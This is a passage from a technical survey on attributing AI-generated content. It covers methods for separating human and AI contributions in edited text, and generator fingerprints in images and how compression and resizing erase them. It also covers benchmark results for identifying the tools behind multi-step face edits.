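If human texts start near 0 and AI texts near 1, a human text with one AI edit would score about 0.4, and an AI draft with human edits about 0.7. But the effect of human editing varied widely, with a spread of 0.30 around the average, so many texts of the two kinds would have similar scores. A reader could not tell from a score of 0.5 whether the person or the AI wrote the first draft.

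For the press statement, A's draft would score near 1, and the officer's changes would lower the score. B's polishing would probably raise it again in the officer's passages and hardly change it in A's. The final score would suggest heavy AI involvement but would not show that two models had contributed.

### Separating content from wording

Evidence about the first draft has to come from something that editing tends to preserve. RACE, a method developed by Li, Sheng and their colleagues, uses the way a text connects its clauses. A parser splits the text into clauses and labels the relations between them, such as Cause, Contrast or Attribution (reporting who said something). If an editor changes "Costs rose because fuel prices doubled" to "Expenditure increased because the price of fuel doubled", the wording changes but the relation is still Cause.

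Li, Sheng and their colleagues counted these relations in different versions of the same texts and scored the similarity of the counts, where 1 means identical proportions. Human originals had an average similarity of 0.92 to their AI-polished versions and 0.84 to AI-generated texts. AI-generated texts had a similarity of 0.95 to their humanized versions. Human writers used more Attribution, while LLMs used more Elaboration, in which one clause adds detail to another.

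These averages support the idea that structure survives editing, but the standard deviations were between 0.07 and 0.12, so using the counts alone would often misclassify a single text. RACE therefore also uses the wording of each clause and the position of each relation in the text's structure. A neural network combines this information to classify the text as human, AI-polished human, AI-generated or humanized AI.

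D2C-Routing, a method by Chen and colleagues, predicts the origin of a text's content separately from the origin of its wording. One component analyzes content, using signs such as how the text refers back to the same people and things. Another analyzes wording, using vocabulary, rhythm and punctuation, and a final step combines the results. The distinction between content and wording comes from HART, a benchmark that Bao and colleagues published in 2025, and both methods use its texts.

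The table gives the share of each class that the methods detected at a false positive rate of 1%. In the main test of RACE, one version of a text could be in the training data while another was in the test data. The second column comes from a stricter test that kept all versions of a text in the same set.

| Content and wording | RACE | RACE, stricter test | D2C-Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human content, human wording | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
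| Human content, AI wording | 83.6% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| AI content, human wording | 75.4% | 67.0% | 74.4% |
| AI content, AI wording | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.0% |

Both methods are good at recognising text that no AI has touched, but worse at telling the AI classes apart. The figures also depend on how researchers split the data. When Chen and colleagues reran RACE on their own split of HART, it detected 57.5% of the fully AI texts, compared with 74.2% in the original study.

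AI content in human wording is the hardest class for D2C-Routing. It judged the content correctly for 94.8% of these texts but the wording for only 64.4%, often classifying the wording as AI-written. Some of these errors may be due to the labels, because HART's humanized texts include AI drafts edited by people or grammar tools, and an editor may leave much of the model's wording in place. Baumler and colleagues found that edited AI drafts stayed closer to AI writing than to the editors' own style.

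It is also unclear how far D2C-Routing separates content from wording. When Chen and colleagues swapped the evidence, giving the signs of wording to the content part and the signs of content to the wording part, the average detection rate was statistically similar. Asking two questions during training did help, but the swap does not show that the content answer depends on content.

### Testing the layers on other texts

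As an outside check, Chen and colleagues applied a system trained on HART, without retraining it, to texts from the 2025 PAN competition, which cover six classes of human and AI collaboration. The AUROC was 0.94 for the origin of the wording but 0.80 for the origin of the content. A comparable classifier that used only the text, without the special features for content, also scored 0.80 for content.

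Wording is therefore easier to judge than content in unfamiliar text. This is a problem for attribution because investigators often want to trace the content. In PAN's interleaved documents, neither the wording nor the content has a single source.

Results for all four classes were worse on unfamiliar texts. On MixSet, another collection of mixed texts, Chen and colleagues' system had an AUROC of 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Li, Sheng and their colleagues tested RACE on kinds of text it had not been trained on. At a false positive rate of 1%, it correctly identified an average of 76.3% of the texts in each class for research papers, 59.7% for essays, 44.3% for news and 30.8% for creative writing.

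The press statement doesn't fit any of the four classes, because an AI wrote it, a person rewrote part of it and another AI polished the result. Li, Sheng and their colleagues acknowledge that they did not study longer sequences of edits like this one.

Applying the scheme to each paragraph would give a more useful answer. The paragraph on costs would have human content and partly AI wording, and the other paragraphs would have AI content and AI wording. This would help show that the false figure came from the officer. But even if the paragraph on costs contained all 133 words the officer rewrote, it would have only about 170 tokens, and Li, Sheng and their colleagues report good results mainly for texts of more than 600 tokens.

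When one model had revised another's text, Li, Sheng and their colleagues labelled the result as AI-generated, so their scheme would treat the two models as the same author. They suggest that the structure of an argument might also identify a particular model, even after heavy human polishing, but leave this for future work.

### Naming the model behind each part

FAID, a detector by Ta and colleagues, comes closer to naming a model. It classifies a text as human, AI or collaborative, and identifies the family of the model involved. Its training data, FAIDSet, has separate labels for texts that a model polished and texts that it continued. An investigator can use the family name to decide which company's models to look at. However, that name applies to the whole document, so a single name would be incomplete for the press statement if A and B came from different families.

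*Word-Level Text Unmixing via Evidence-Preserving Ownership Routing with Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating the sources of a text without naming them. For example, it sorts "the the volcano erupts chef cooks" into "the volcano erupts" and "the chef cooks". A language model assigns the words to sources one at a time, taking into account the words it has already assigned. The method can't add, drop or change words, but it needs to be given the number of sources in advance.

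The method assigned 74.6% of words correctly in artificial mixtures of two to four sources. Accuracy was about 62% on meeting transcripts with two or three speakers, and 59.1% on simulated streams of text from two to four sources. Because the method's groups are unlabeled, these figures use whichever matching of groups to true sources gives the most correct words. With two equally long sources, even a random grouping would therefore score at least 50%.

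He and colleagues did not test the method on texts that people and AI had written together, and there is reason to expect it to do worse on them. The volcano and the chef belong to different sentences, so meaning helps to separate them. When B polishes a sentence by A, both models' words form one sentence with one meaning. Recovery was already worse in their tests when the sources resembled each other.

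An investigator could instead combine existing tools, first finding the AI passages and then running a model classifier on each one, but errors would accumulate across the two steps. If the first step finds 80% of AI passages with the right boundaries, and the classifier names the right model for 60% of those, only 48% of all AI passages would have both the right boundaries and the right name.

The two steps also call for passages of different lengths. A short passage is more likely to have a single author, but it contains less evidence about which model that was. Modarres and colleagues' accuracy on edited answers fell by about half when they had only 50 words to work with. In a closely edited text, however, a longer passage will contain several authors' words.

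Finding a boundary between two models' passages is harder than finding one between human and AI writing, because the score has to distinguish the two models from each other. If it separates them half as well, the passages must be four times as long to meet the condition for finding boundaries. The investigator also needs to know which models to compare before looking for the boundary, but the models are easier to identify once their passages have been separated. Watermarks that survive editing could avoid this problem, since a program can look for shifts in a watermark score instead.

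Small boundary errors can also make the test for a named model give the wrong result. In the earlier illustration of a likelihood test, a text failed the test for A once more than 25% of its words were human. In the two-thirds of the statement that A drafted and the officer left unchanged, B has replaced 20% of the words. If A assigns B's words probabilities as low as those it assigns human words, a boundary error that added about 18 of the officer's words, roughly one sentence, would make this part fail the test.

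## How image forensics identifies the generator, and what compression and resizing do to it

An image gives an investigator much more data than a text. A 400-word statement has about 500 tokens, while a 1,024-by-1,024 image has more than a million pixels, and the generator's traces can run through all of them, though they are faint. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, point out that social networks routinely resize and compress images, which can remove the traces even when nobody intended to hide anything. Posting a text online usually doesn't change its words.

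### Where an image's fingerprint comes from

The idea of an image fingerprint comes from camera forensics. A camera leaves the same faint noise pattern in every photo it takes, so an investigator can match a photo to a camera. Corvi and colleagues looked for similar patterns in generated images, in four steps:

1. A filter removes the noise from an image, leaving an estimate of the scene.
2. Subtracting this estimate from the original image leaves the noise.
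3. Averaging the noise from 1,000 images by one generator cancels most of what is specific to each picture and keeps what they share.
4. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, shows whether the shared part repeats at regular intervals.

Images from every generative adversarial network (GAN) examined had strong peaks at certain frequencies, meaning that they contained a repeating pattern. GANs are an older type of generator, trained to fool a second network that tries to spot generated images. Among diffusion models, Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion also produced strong peaks, but OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced only weak ones.

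Much of the repetition comes from upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small grid of numbers towards the size of the final image. Doubling the width means filling a gap next to every existing value. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) explains that filling the gaps with zeros copies the small grid's frequencies into the high frequencies of the large one. Whatever later layers don't filter out of these copies shows up as bright spots at fixed positions in the spectrum.

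Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, tested this explanation by training three versions of one GAN that differed only in how they filled the gaps during upsampling. A simple classifier that used frequencies could tell generated images from real photos 98.2% of the time when the GAN copied the nearest pixel, 86.0% when it also smoothed the copied values, and 84.2% with heavier smoothing. Upsampling therefore seems to cause much of the pattern, which a developer can weaken by smoothing.

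Generators leave different fingerprints partly because they use different upsampling methods, which affect the spectrum differently, as *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* (2023) notes. Their learned parameters also affect the fingerprint. In *ImageAttributionBench*, Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging procedure on current generators and found that most left weaker frequency traces than the early GANs did.

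### Why compression, blur and resizing remove the evidence

Frank and colleagues read fingerprints with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The DCT describes a row of pixels as a sum of waves. The first wave is flat, and each later one rises and falls faster. A number called a coefficient measures how much of each wave the row contains. Slow changes, such as the shading of a sky, need only the slow waves, while sharp edges and fine texture need the fast ones.

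Suppose a plain grey wall should have a brightness of 100 everywhere, but upsampling has added a faint repeating pattern, so that four neighbouring pixels have the values 101, 99, 99 and 101. The DCT of four pixels uses four waves, and two of them matter here:

- Flat wave: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5
- Wave with one full cycle: 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5

To find a coefficient, the program multiplies each pixel by the wave's value at that position and adds up the results. The flat wave's coefficient is 200, which represents the wall, and the full cycle's is 2, which represents the fingerprint. The other two waves have coefficients of zero.

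JPEG applies a two-dimensional version of this transform to 8×8-pixel blocks. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine detail, which people hardly notice, and they grow as the quality setting falls. With a step of 10, the 200 becomes 20, which the decoder multiplies back to 200. The 2 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. All four decoded pixels are therefore 100, which removes the fingerprint without visibly changing the wall.

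Suppose a generator leaves a faint pattern on a plain wall, so that brightness along a row of pixels repeats 101, 99, 99, 101 instead of staying at 100. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, it halves the pattern's strength and leaves the wall's average brightness at 100. Halving the image's width by averaging these pixels in pairs removes the pattern entirely, because each pair contains a 101 and a 99. Other size changes may keep the pattern but alter its spacing, which moves its peak in the frequency spectrum away from where a classifier was trained to detect it.

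Frank and colleagues used a small neural network to classify images as real photos or the output of one of four GANs. It was right for 99.6% of unaltered bedroom images, compared with 20% for guessing. To measure how much alterations reduce this accuracy, they then altered about half of the images in several ways.

| Alteration | Trained on unaltered images | Trained on altered images too |
|---|---|---|
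| Cropping | 83.5% | 98.8% |
| JPEG compression | 71.9% | 94.8% |
| Blur | 61.4% | 93.6% |
| Added noise | 49.0% | 89.6% |

Half of the test images were unaltered, so accuracy on the altered ones must have fallen further than these figures show. As with Armstrong's paraphrased texts, a classifier trained on altered examples could still use much of the evidence.

### Reading patches and pretrained features

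A classifier can also make a prediction for each of several small patches of the image and combine the predictions by voting. A patch shows little of the subject, so the classifier has to rely on texture. Some methods pick the plainest patches, since generators tend to render them less accurately than detailed areas.

Another approach reuses a network trained for a different purpose. Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution*, used CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. They collected ten reference images from each of ten generators and attributed a new image to the generator whose reference it most resembled. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. They compared images at different depths in CLIP's 24 layers.

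| CLIP layer | References of any subject | References of the same kind of subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38.3% | 56.7% |
| 12 | 67.1% | 85.3% |
| 24 | 21.0% | 29.3% |

The last layer mostly represents what a picture shows, so it matches cars with cars whichever generator made them. The middle layers keep more information about the generator, but the subject still interferes with the matching. Comparing a generated face with other faces, rather than with a mixture of subjects, raised accuracy at layer 12 by 18 percentage points. With 100 references per generator, all showing the same kind of subject, accuracy reached 95.7%.

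JPEG compression at quality 70 lowered the 85.3% result to 40.8%. Layer 17 worked best on compressed images, at 50.3%, so an investigator would ideally know how an image was processed before choosing a layer.

### ImageAttributionBench: 31 generators under harder conditions

Mou and colleagues built the largest recent test of these approaches. They took real photos of ten kinds of subject, including cats, human faces, bedrooms and churches, and had a model write captions for most of them. They gave the same captions to 17 open-weight and 14 commercial generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Midjourney, GPT-Image and Gemini. Each generator made 2,000 images per subject. Including the real photos, the collection has about 640,000 images.

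They trained 13 methods and tested each in four conditions. In the first and easiest, the test images were unaltered and covered the same subjects as the training images. In the second, they shrank the test images to a half or a quarter of their size, compressed them at two JPEG qualities, or blurred them at two strengths. In the third, they trained each method on a single subject and tested it on the other nine. The fourth combined new subjects with degraded images. Counting "real photo" as a possible answer, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

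| Method | Unaltered | Degraded | New subjects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-DFA | 97.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7% | 67.6% | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| RepMix | 90.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 49.4% |
| PatchForensics | 93.8% | 38.4% | 69.9% | 32.5% |
| DNA-Det | 92.9% | 38.0% | 71.3% | 27.3% |
| DCT-CNN | 75.2% | 27.7% | 29.4% | 14.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 90.4% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 24.2% |

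Frank and colleagues' frequency classifier, DCT-CNN, was nearly perfect on four GANs in 2020 but reached only 75.2% here, even on unaltered images. This test included many more candidate generators, and their frequency traces were fainter.

Average accuracy varied widely with the kind of degradation. It was still 80.5% on half-size images but 59.5% on quarter-size ones. It was 45.8% at JPEG quality 65, 36.3% at quality 30, and 19.4% after the stronger blur.

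The unaltered condition may have been easier than it looks. The generators produced images between 384 and 1,920 pixels wide, and the researchers resized them all to 256 by 256 pixels before classification. Shrinking images by different amounts could leave different traces, and a classifier might learn those instead of the traces left by the generator.

Detection loses much less accuracy than attribution when images are compressed, as it does when text is rewritten. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) presents a detector that only has to separate generated images from real ones. On a different benchmark, its average accuracy across the two classes fell from 92.8% at the highest JPEG quality to 90.4% at a quality of 30.

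### The shortcut through image content

Omni-DFA seems to have solved the problem of degradation, with an average of 90.0%, but it loses more than half of its accuracy on new subjects, probably because it learned how each generator draws particular things. All the generators received the same captions, so the presence of a cat doesn't identify the generator. But one generator may draw fur or eyes differently from the others, and a classifier trained only on cats can use that difference, though it won't help with images of bedrooms.

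Mou and colleagues found evidence of this shortcut when they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on images of cats. The classifier did better on dogs and wild animals than on less similar subjects. Across several methods and training subjects, accuracy was higher when the test images' captions were more similar to the training images' captions.

The amount of training data may also explain part of the drop. A method had about 16,000 training images per generator, covering all ten subjects, in the first condition, but only 1,800, all of one subject, in the new-subject condition. Mou and colleagues didn't test a middle case, such as training on nine subjects and testing on the tenth, which would be closer to what a real investigator could do.

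The table suggests a trade-off between the two kinds of evidence. PatchForensics does well on new subjects because it relies on fine texture, which carries over from cats to bedrooms. But compression destroys that texture, and the model's accuracy on familiar subjects falls to 14.6% at a JPEG quality of 65. ResNet-50 does worse on new subjects but better under compression, which would make sense if it relies on visible features that survive compression but are specific to one subject.

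RepMix came closest to avoiding the trade-off. During training, it blends the internal features of different images, which makes it harder for the network to depend on any one picture's content. It had the best result with both difficulties combined, but that was only 49.4%.

### A signal that survives social platforms

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, found a more durable signal in the decoder. In many generators, the decoder is half of a network called a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose other half can turn an image back into a compressed code. Their method, SpCon, encodes and decodes the suspect image twice with a candidate generator's VAE. Each pass changes the image slightly, and the generator's own images change differently from other images.

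Earlier methods reduced these changes to one number for the whole image, such as the ratio of the second change to the first. SpCon compares the two changes in 16 frequency bands for each of three colours, which gives 48 numbers. If the first pass causes a change with an energy of 8 in one band and the second causes a change with an energy of 2, SpCon records the logarithm of 8/2. If compression halves both energies, the result stays the same because 4/1 equals 8/2. This protection is incomplete because processing may affect the two changes unequally.

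Wang and colleagues sent images through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook with the default settings and downloaded the results. SpCon identified the correct generator out of seven for 99.8% of unaltered images and 87.2% of the downloaded ones, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. It had not been trained on images from these platforms. Its most common mistake was attributing Stable Diffusion 2 images to Stable Diffusion 1.

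Several alterations in a row did much more damage than one. The AUROC for checking one generator was 0.98 after a single alteration, 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three. Resizing or compression alone did almost no harm, but resizing followed by compression lowered the AUROC to 0.77. Brightening followed by compression left it at 0.96, although brightening changed the pixel values far more than resizing did, so how different an image looks is a poor guide to how much evidence it has lost.

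SpCon also has limits that better robustness would not remove. Three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 use the same VAE, and SpCon separated the medium version from the large one with an AUROC of at most 0.55. The method also needs a copy of the candidate generator's VAE. Anyone can download the VAE of an open-weight generator, but if a commercial developer keeps its decoder private, outsiders would have to rely on other evidence, such as a watermark.

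Attackers may also alter images deliberately to evade attribution. An attacker who had the investigator's fitted statistics could reduce the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.31 by changing each colour value by at most one level out of 255. With only public information and changes of up to eight levels, the attacks Wang and colleagues tried left the AUROC at about 0.95. An investigator would therefore need to keep the statistics secret, which makes it harder for an accused company to check the result.

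### Near-perfect scores in the 2026 challenge

The Synthetic Image Attribution Challenge of 2026 produced much higher figures. Its organisers supplied 10,000 face images from ten open-weight generators, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. They altered the test images with operations such as compression, cropping, blur and conversion to grey, but did not disclose the exact alterations. The entry described in *A Multi-View and Confusion-Guided Ensemble Framework for Robust Synthetic Image Attribution* (Qu, 2026) scored 99.53% on the public part of the test and 99.20% on the part the organisers kept hidden until the end.

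Qu combined four networks: one that used frequencies as well as pixels, one built to find signs of manipulation, and two with general pretrained features, including CLIP. Qu trained them on images that were randomly compressed, resized, blurred, cropped, rotated or converted to greyscale. Individually, the networks scored between 95.5% and 97.6%. The combined system still confused Stable Diffusion 3 with Stable Diffusion 3.5, so Qu added a separate classifier for that pair, which raised the public score from 99.27% to 99.53%.

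These results show that routine processing doesn't have to defeat attribution when the investigator can prepare for it. But the test conditions favoured the classifier. Every image showed a face, so the shortcut through content helped, and the training alterations covered most of those in the test. Every test image also came from one of ten known generators, which had made the whole picture without another tool. Judging by Omni-DFA's scores, such a system could do worse on new subjects.

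### Generators absent from training

Neither the challenge nor ImageAttributionBench included images from an unlisted generator. Li, Bongini and their colleagues ran a small test of this by removing each of their ten generators in turn and checking whether low similarity to all the remaining references revealed that the source was missing. The AUROC was 0.66 with references of any subject and 0.74 with references of the same kind of subject. The method was much better at choosing among known generators, naming the right one for 86.2% of images with same-subject references.

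A generator missing from an attribution method's list of candidates is probably hardest to recognise as missing when it is related to one on the list. Corvi and colleagues trained a detector on real photos and images by Latent Diffusion, then tested it on resized and compressed images by other generators. It distinguished Stable Diffusion's images from real photos with 99.7% accuracy, even though its training data included no Stable Diffusion images, because the two generators leave similar fingerprints. For DALL-E 2, accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing. An attribution method with only Latent Diffusion on its list might well attribute Stable Diffusion's images to it.

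Training on many artificial generators can prepare a fingerprint reader for unknown ones. *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* takes this approach, and Li, Bongini and their colleagues tested the resulting reader on their ten generators. It was right for 79.3% of images with references of any subject and 86.1% with references of the same kind. This 7-point gap is much smaller than CLIP's 18, so the training seems to have made the reader less dependent on subject matter. The reader still needs reference images from a generator before it can name that generator.

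Wang and colleagues' results show how much an investigator loses by not knowing the alternatives. The researchers set a cut-off in advance, aiming for 1% false positives, and measured how many of a generator's images SpCon recognised after they had passed through the three platforms. The actual false positive rate was at most 0.7%.

| Reference images available | Images recognised |
|---|---|
| Candidate and all its rivals in the test | 66.1% |
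| Candidate, one unrelated generator and some real photos | 39.5% |
| Candidate only | 9.1% |

Even the result in the last row benefits from some knowledge of the rival generators, because the researchers used images from those generators to set the cut-off. In a real case with an unlisted generator, an investigator would have to choose the cut-off without such images and couldn't be sure that the false positive rate would stay below 1%.

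## Tracing an image that several tools or people have edited

In ImageAttributionBench and the 2026 attribution challenge, a single generator produced each synthetic image. But several people may have edited a picture that circulates online. One might swap a face, another smooth the skin and a third change the background, each with a different program. Naming only one of these programs is then incomplete, and can mislead an investigator who finds the skin-smoothing tool but misses the face swap.

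### How a later edit covers earlier traces

How much of an earlier tool's trace survives depends largely on how many pixels the later tool rewrites. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of inpainting, the use of a generative model to change a selected part of a photo. In a spliced edit, the software pastes the new region into the original picture and leaves the other pixels alone. In a fully regenerated image, the model regenerates every pixel, although only the selected region looks different.

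Suppose generator A made a picture, and someone uses editor B to replace a hat that covers 10% of it. If B splices in only the new hat, the other 90% of the pixels still carry A's fingerprint, and a classifier that examines small patches could find it there. If B regenerates the whole picture, the result still shows the person and the room from A's version, but B has replaced the fine texture that carried A's fingerprint.

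Many diffusion editors alter the whole image, even when the edit covers only one region, because they compress the image into a code and then decode it. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that this process alone caused about 97% of the change in the frequency spectrum outside the edited region. It can also weaken a watermark there, as Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReliaGuard*.

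In *Modelship Attribution*, Tan, Zhang and Zhou (2025) passed faces through three programs that replace parts of a face, in varying orders. One of them, StyleMapGAN, regenerates the whole image. In their example, its outputs had very similar spectra at different stages of editing, so the spectrum gave little sign of which programs had been used earlier.

The last tool used on an image is usually the easiest to identify. In *FakeChain*, Heo and Woo (2025) made deepfakes in up to three steps and found that detectors rely heavily on traces of the final step. The detectors did much worse when they had not been trained on the final tool's output. This reliance on the final step is a problem for accountability if a harmless edit covers an earlier harmful one.

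### Naming every tool used on a portrait

Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Tool Image Editing Attribution in Facial Forgery*, tested whether a classifier could name all the tools behind an edited face. They started with 200 real portraits and applied up to five edits to each, using six programs:

- FaceFusion and DiffSwap swap one person's face for another's.
- SHMT and CSD-MT change makeup and skin.
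- FLUX.1 Kontext edits images according to written instructions.
- OpenCV is a library of conventional image-processing functions, with no generative model.

A face swap could only be the first edit, and no tool appeared twice in a series. The collection contains 517,540 edited images. Liu and colleagues kept an edit only if it changed the picture moderately and a vision-language model judged it successful, so the collection excludes very slight edits, which probably leave the weakest traces.

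Liu and colleagues' method, DPEC, predicts separately whether each kind of tool was involved. It slides a small window across the image, computes the frequencies at each position, and combines them with features of the pixels. It uses both because some tools that change pixels by similar amounts change the frequencies differently, and vice versa. As training goes on, DPEC gives more weight to images with many edits, which are harder.

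The six programs have only five labels because the two face-swapping programs share one. The table shows how often DPEC and three other methods, which Liu and colleagues trained on the same collection, identified exactly the right set.

| Method | One edit | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPEC | 99.4% | 98.1% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 87.4% |
| F3-Net | 97.5% | 95.2% | 91.3% | 85.5% | 80.9% |
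| FatFormer | 95.1% | 90.7% | 80.7% | 70.3% | 61.1% |
| Xception | 85.1% | 70.1% | 54.4% | 36.1% | 25.7% |

Every method got worse as edits accumulated, but by very different amounts. DPEC lost 12 percentage points between one edit and five, while Xception, a general image classifier, lost 59. Most of the five-edit images evidently still contained traces of the earlier tools, but Xception couldn't separate them.

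The size of the edits mattered too. For images with four or five edits, Liu and colleagues checked whether the first two edits, and the last two, had changed more than half of the face. When large edits came first and small ones last, DPEC named the exact set for 95.6% of images and found the first tool in 99.7%. When small edits came first and large ones last, those figures fell to 85.1% and 91.1%. These results are consistent with large edits overwriting what is underneath.

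### Why 97% per tool means 87% per image

The figures in the table are strict accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if all five labels are right. Per-tool accuracy is the share of individual labels that are right. On images with five edits, DPEC's per-tool accuracy was 97.4%. If errors on different labels are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.974⁵, or about 88%, close to the 87.4% that Liu and colleagues measured. Xception's per-tool accuracy was 80.1%, but its strict accuracy was only 25.7%.

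Per-tool accuracy especially overstates performance when an image has had few edits. After one edit, the correct answer for four of the five labels is "not used", so a program that always answered "no tools" would score 80% per tool. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model that Liu and colleagues tested without training it for the task, got 67.0% of the labels right on these single-edit images but the exact set right for only 5.0% of them.

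Strict accuracy is less informative for images with five edits. They all involve all five kinds of tool, so a program that always answered "all five" would be right every time. The 87.4% therefore shows how often DPEC avoids missing a tool, but doesn't measure false attribution. The 89.2% for four edits is a better guide to false attribution, because exactly one of the five labels is wrong for each of those images and DPEC has to leave it out.

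### Recovering the order of the edits

A list of the tools used on an image doesn't show the order in which they were used. Liu and colleagues adapted DPEC to predict that order, and it gave the exact sequence for 12.64% of all test images and only 1.67% of those with five edits. With five edits, the face swap always comes first and the other four tools can follow in 24 orders, so picking one of these at random would be right 4.2% of the time.

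Liu and colleagues suggest that the order of some edits may not affect the result. If one program recolours the lips and another darkens the eyebrows, and neither changes any other pixels, both orders can produce the same file. No method could then recover the order from the image. Overlapping edits can leave evidence of their order. For example, smoothing the skin softens blush that is already there, but not blush added later.

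Tan and colleagues got much better results in a simpler experiment. They replaced the nose, eyes, mouth and eyebrows of each face one at a time, in random order. Each of their three programs made at least one of the four replacements. This produced 16,740 series of edits covering 19 different sequences of programs, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time.

Tan and colleagues' method compares one version of the image with an earlier one, focuses on the areas that changed, and predicts the programs one after another. It recovered the exact sequence 76.0% of the time. But an investigator would rarely have the intermediate images, which the editors may never have saved. When the method was given only the final image, the figure fell to 64.5%.

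That is still far above 1.67%. The test was easier because there were always four edits, only three programs, and a separate part of the face for each edit. The method was also designed to recover sequences, whereas Liu and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt with a method built for another purpose. Together, the results suggest that investigators could recover the order of some series of edits, but they don't show that investigators could do so for any given series.

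*SEED* (Hoi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied series of edits made with newer editors. Diffusion models made one to four changes to each of its 91,526 portraits, such as adding a hat or recolouring the lips. The paper's method, FAITH, predicts the changes and their order, for example "glasses, eyebrows, lipstick, hat". It recovered the exact series for 93.0% of images with one edit, 77.1% with two, 50.4% with three and 24.5% with four.

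Ordinary processing reduces these figures further. A fifth of the images in the test set were unedited, so a program that always answered "no edits" would have scored 20%. FAITH was exactly right for 67.3% of the images, but this fell to 39.7% after the heaviest compression that Hoi and colleagues tried and to 12.2% after the strongest added noise.

FAITH doesn't identify the model behind any of the edits. An edit history could still help with attribution by showing an investigator which parts of the face to examine for each editor's traces. Hoi and colleagues recorded which of three editors made each change in SEED, so other researchers could use it to test this.

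### From faces to real cases

All three collections contain only faces, which probably makes the task easier. Eyes and lips are in predictable places, so a classifier can learn what each tool does to them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that facial structure helped their analysis. Their test images also come from only about 20 of the 200 original portraits, a small sample of faces despite the size of the collection.

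DPEC is a closed-set method, and Liu and colleagues say that its predictions are unreliable for images edited with an unfamiliar tool. In a separate test of detection, they trained a version of DPEC on face swaps from FaceForensics++, a public collection. It told real faces from fake ones with 92.2% accuracy on that collection but 78.6% on another, Celeb-DF. Even a correct "face swap" label doesn't show whether someone used FaceFusion or DiffSwap, although the swap may be the edit that matters most to the person in the picture.

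These experiments include almost no editing by hand. The closest thing is the use of OpenCV filters, which a script applied in the same way to thousands of images. No one chose where to brush, how hard and when to stop, as a person retouching a portrait does, so the studies don't measure the effect of a skilled retoucher.

None of the three studies tested whether an investigator could still name the generator of a wholly synthetic portrait after other tools had edited it. Each series of edits started from a real photograph, so the right answer was always a list of editors. The evidence on overwriting suggests that success would depend mainly on whether any later tool regenerated the whole image.

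### Edits to ordinary photographs

Researchers studying ordinary photographs have mostly tried to determine whether and where someone used AI to edit a picture. Mareen and colleagues collected about 271,000 inpainted versions of everyday photos. Methods for locating an edit could find spliced regions but performed poorly when a model had regenerated the whole image. Methods for detecting synthetic images could recognise regenerated pictures but couldn't show which part someone had meant to change.

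Methods for locating edits worked better on regenerated images after training on such images. However, they did worse when Mareen and colleagues placed the edited regions at random instead of around objects, so the methods had partly learned to detect objects. Sharpening and enlarging a picture with a generative model also weakened the evidence considerably.

A method that uses patches of an image might name the source of each region separately. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) presents one that identified the source of 98.9% of images in a collection with 25 possible sources, and 95.0% in one with 27. The paper found that the method relies on fine, local detail, which a spliced edit would leave intact in the rest of the picture. But these figures are for naming one source per image, and a small edited region would provide fewer patches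 to work with.

Attribution becomes much easier if the investigator has the original photo. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EditTrack*, use it to test each candidate editor by repeating the edit:

1. A captioning model describes the original and the suspicious image, and software combines the two descriptions into an editing instruction.
2. Each candidate editor applies this instruction to both images.
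3. Software measures how closely each result resembles the suspicious image in layout, content and colour.
4. A classifier uses all the measurements to name an editor, or to conclude that the suspicious image doesn't come from this original.

Suppose someone used editor B to turn a dog in a photo into a cat. Given the original photo and a similar instruction, B should produce a similar cat, while another editor will probably produce a different one. If B is given the edited photo instead, it should change little. The investigator doesn't need the exact instruction or access to the editors' parameters.

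With five candidate editors, EditTrack identified the right one for 97.6% of edited photographs and 95.2% of edited artworks. A classifier given only the suspicious images was right for 33.2% and 42.8%, respectively. It was trained on just 120 edited images per editor, so more data might have narrowed the gap, but the original image clearly provides a lot of information.

Jiang and colleagues also tested an editor missing from the list by leaving out FireFlow, one of the five, and adding "unknown editor" as a possible answer. EditTrack returned "unknown editor" for 83% of FireFlow's images. But it also returned it for 21% of the pairs in which the suspicious image didn't come from the original, so this result would be weak evidence that anyone had edited the photo.

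This approach suits a news agency that finds an altered copy of its own photograph. It can't help when the original is private or never existed. Jiang and colleagues tested only single edits. A second editor would complicate the comparison, because repeating the first edit would no longer reproduce the final picture.

### When one model writes the description and another draws the picture

Models can also work in sequence without editing the same pixels. Someone might ask a language model to describe a scene in detail, then give the description to an image generator. The generator produces every pixel, but much of the content comes from the language model.

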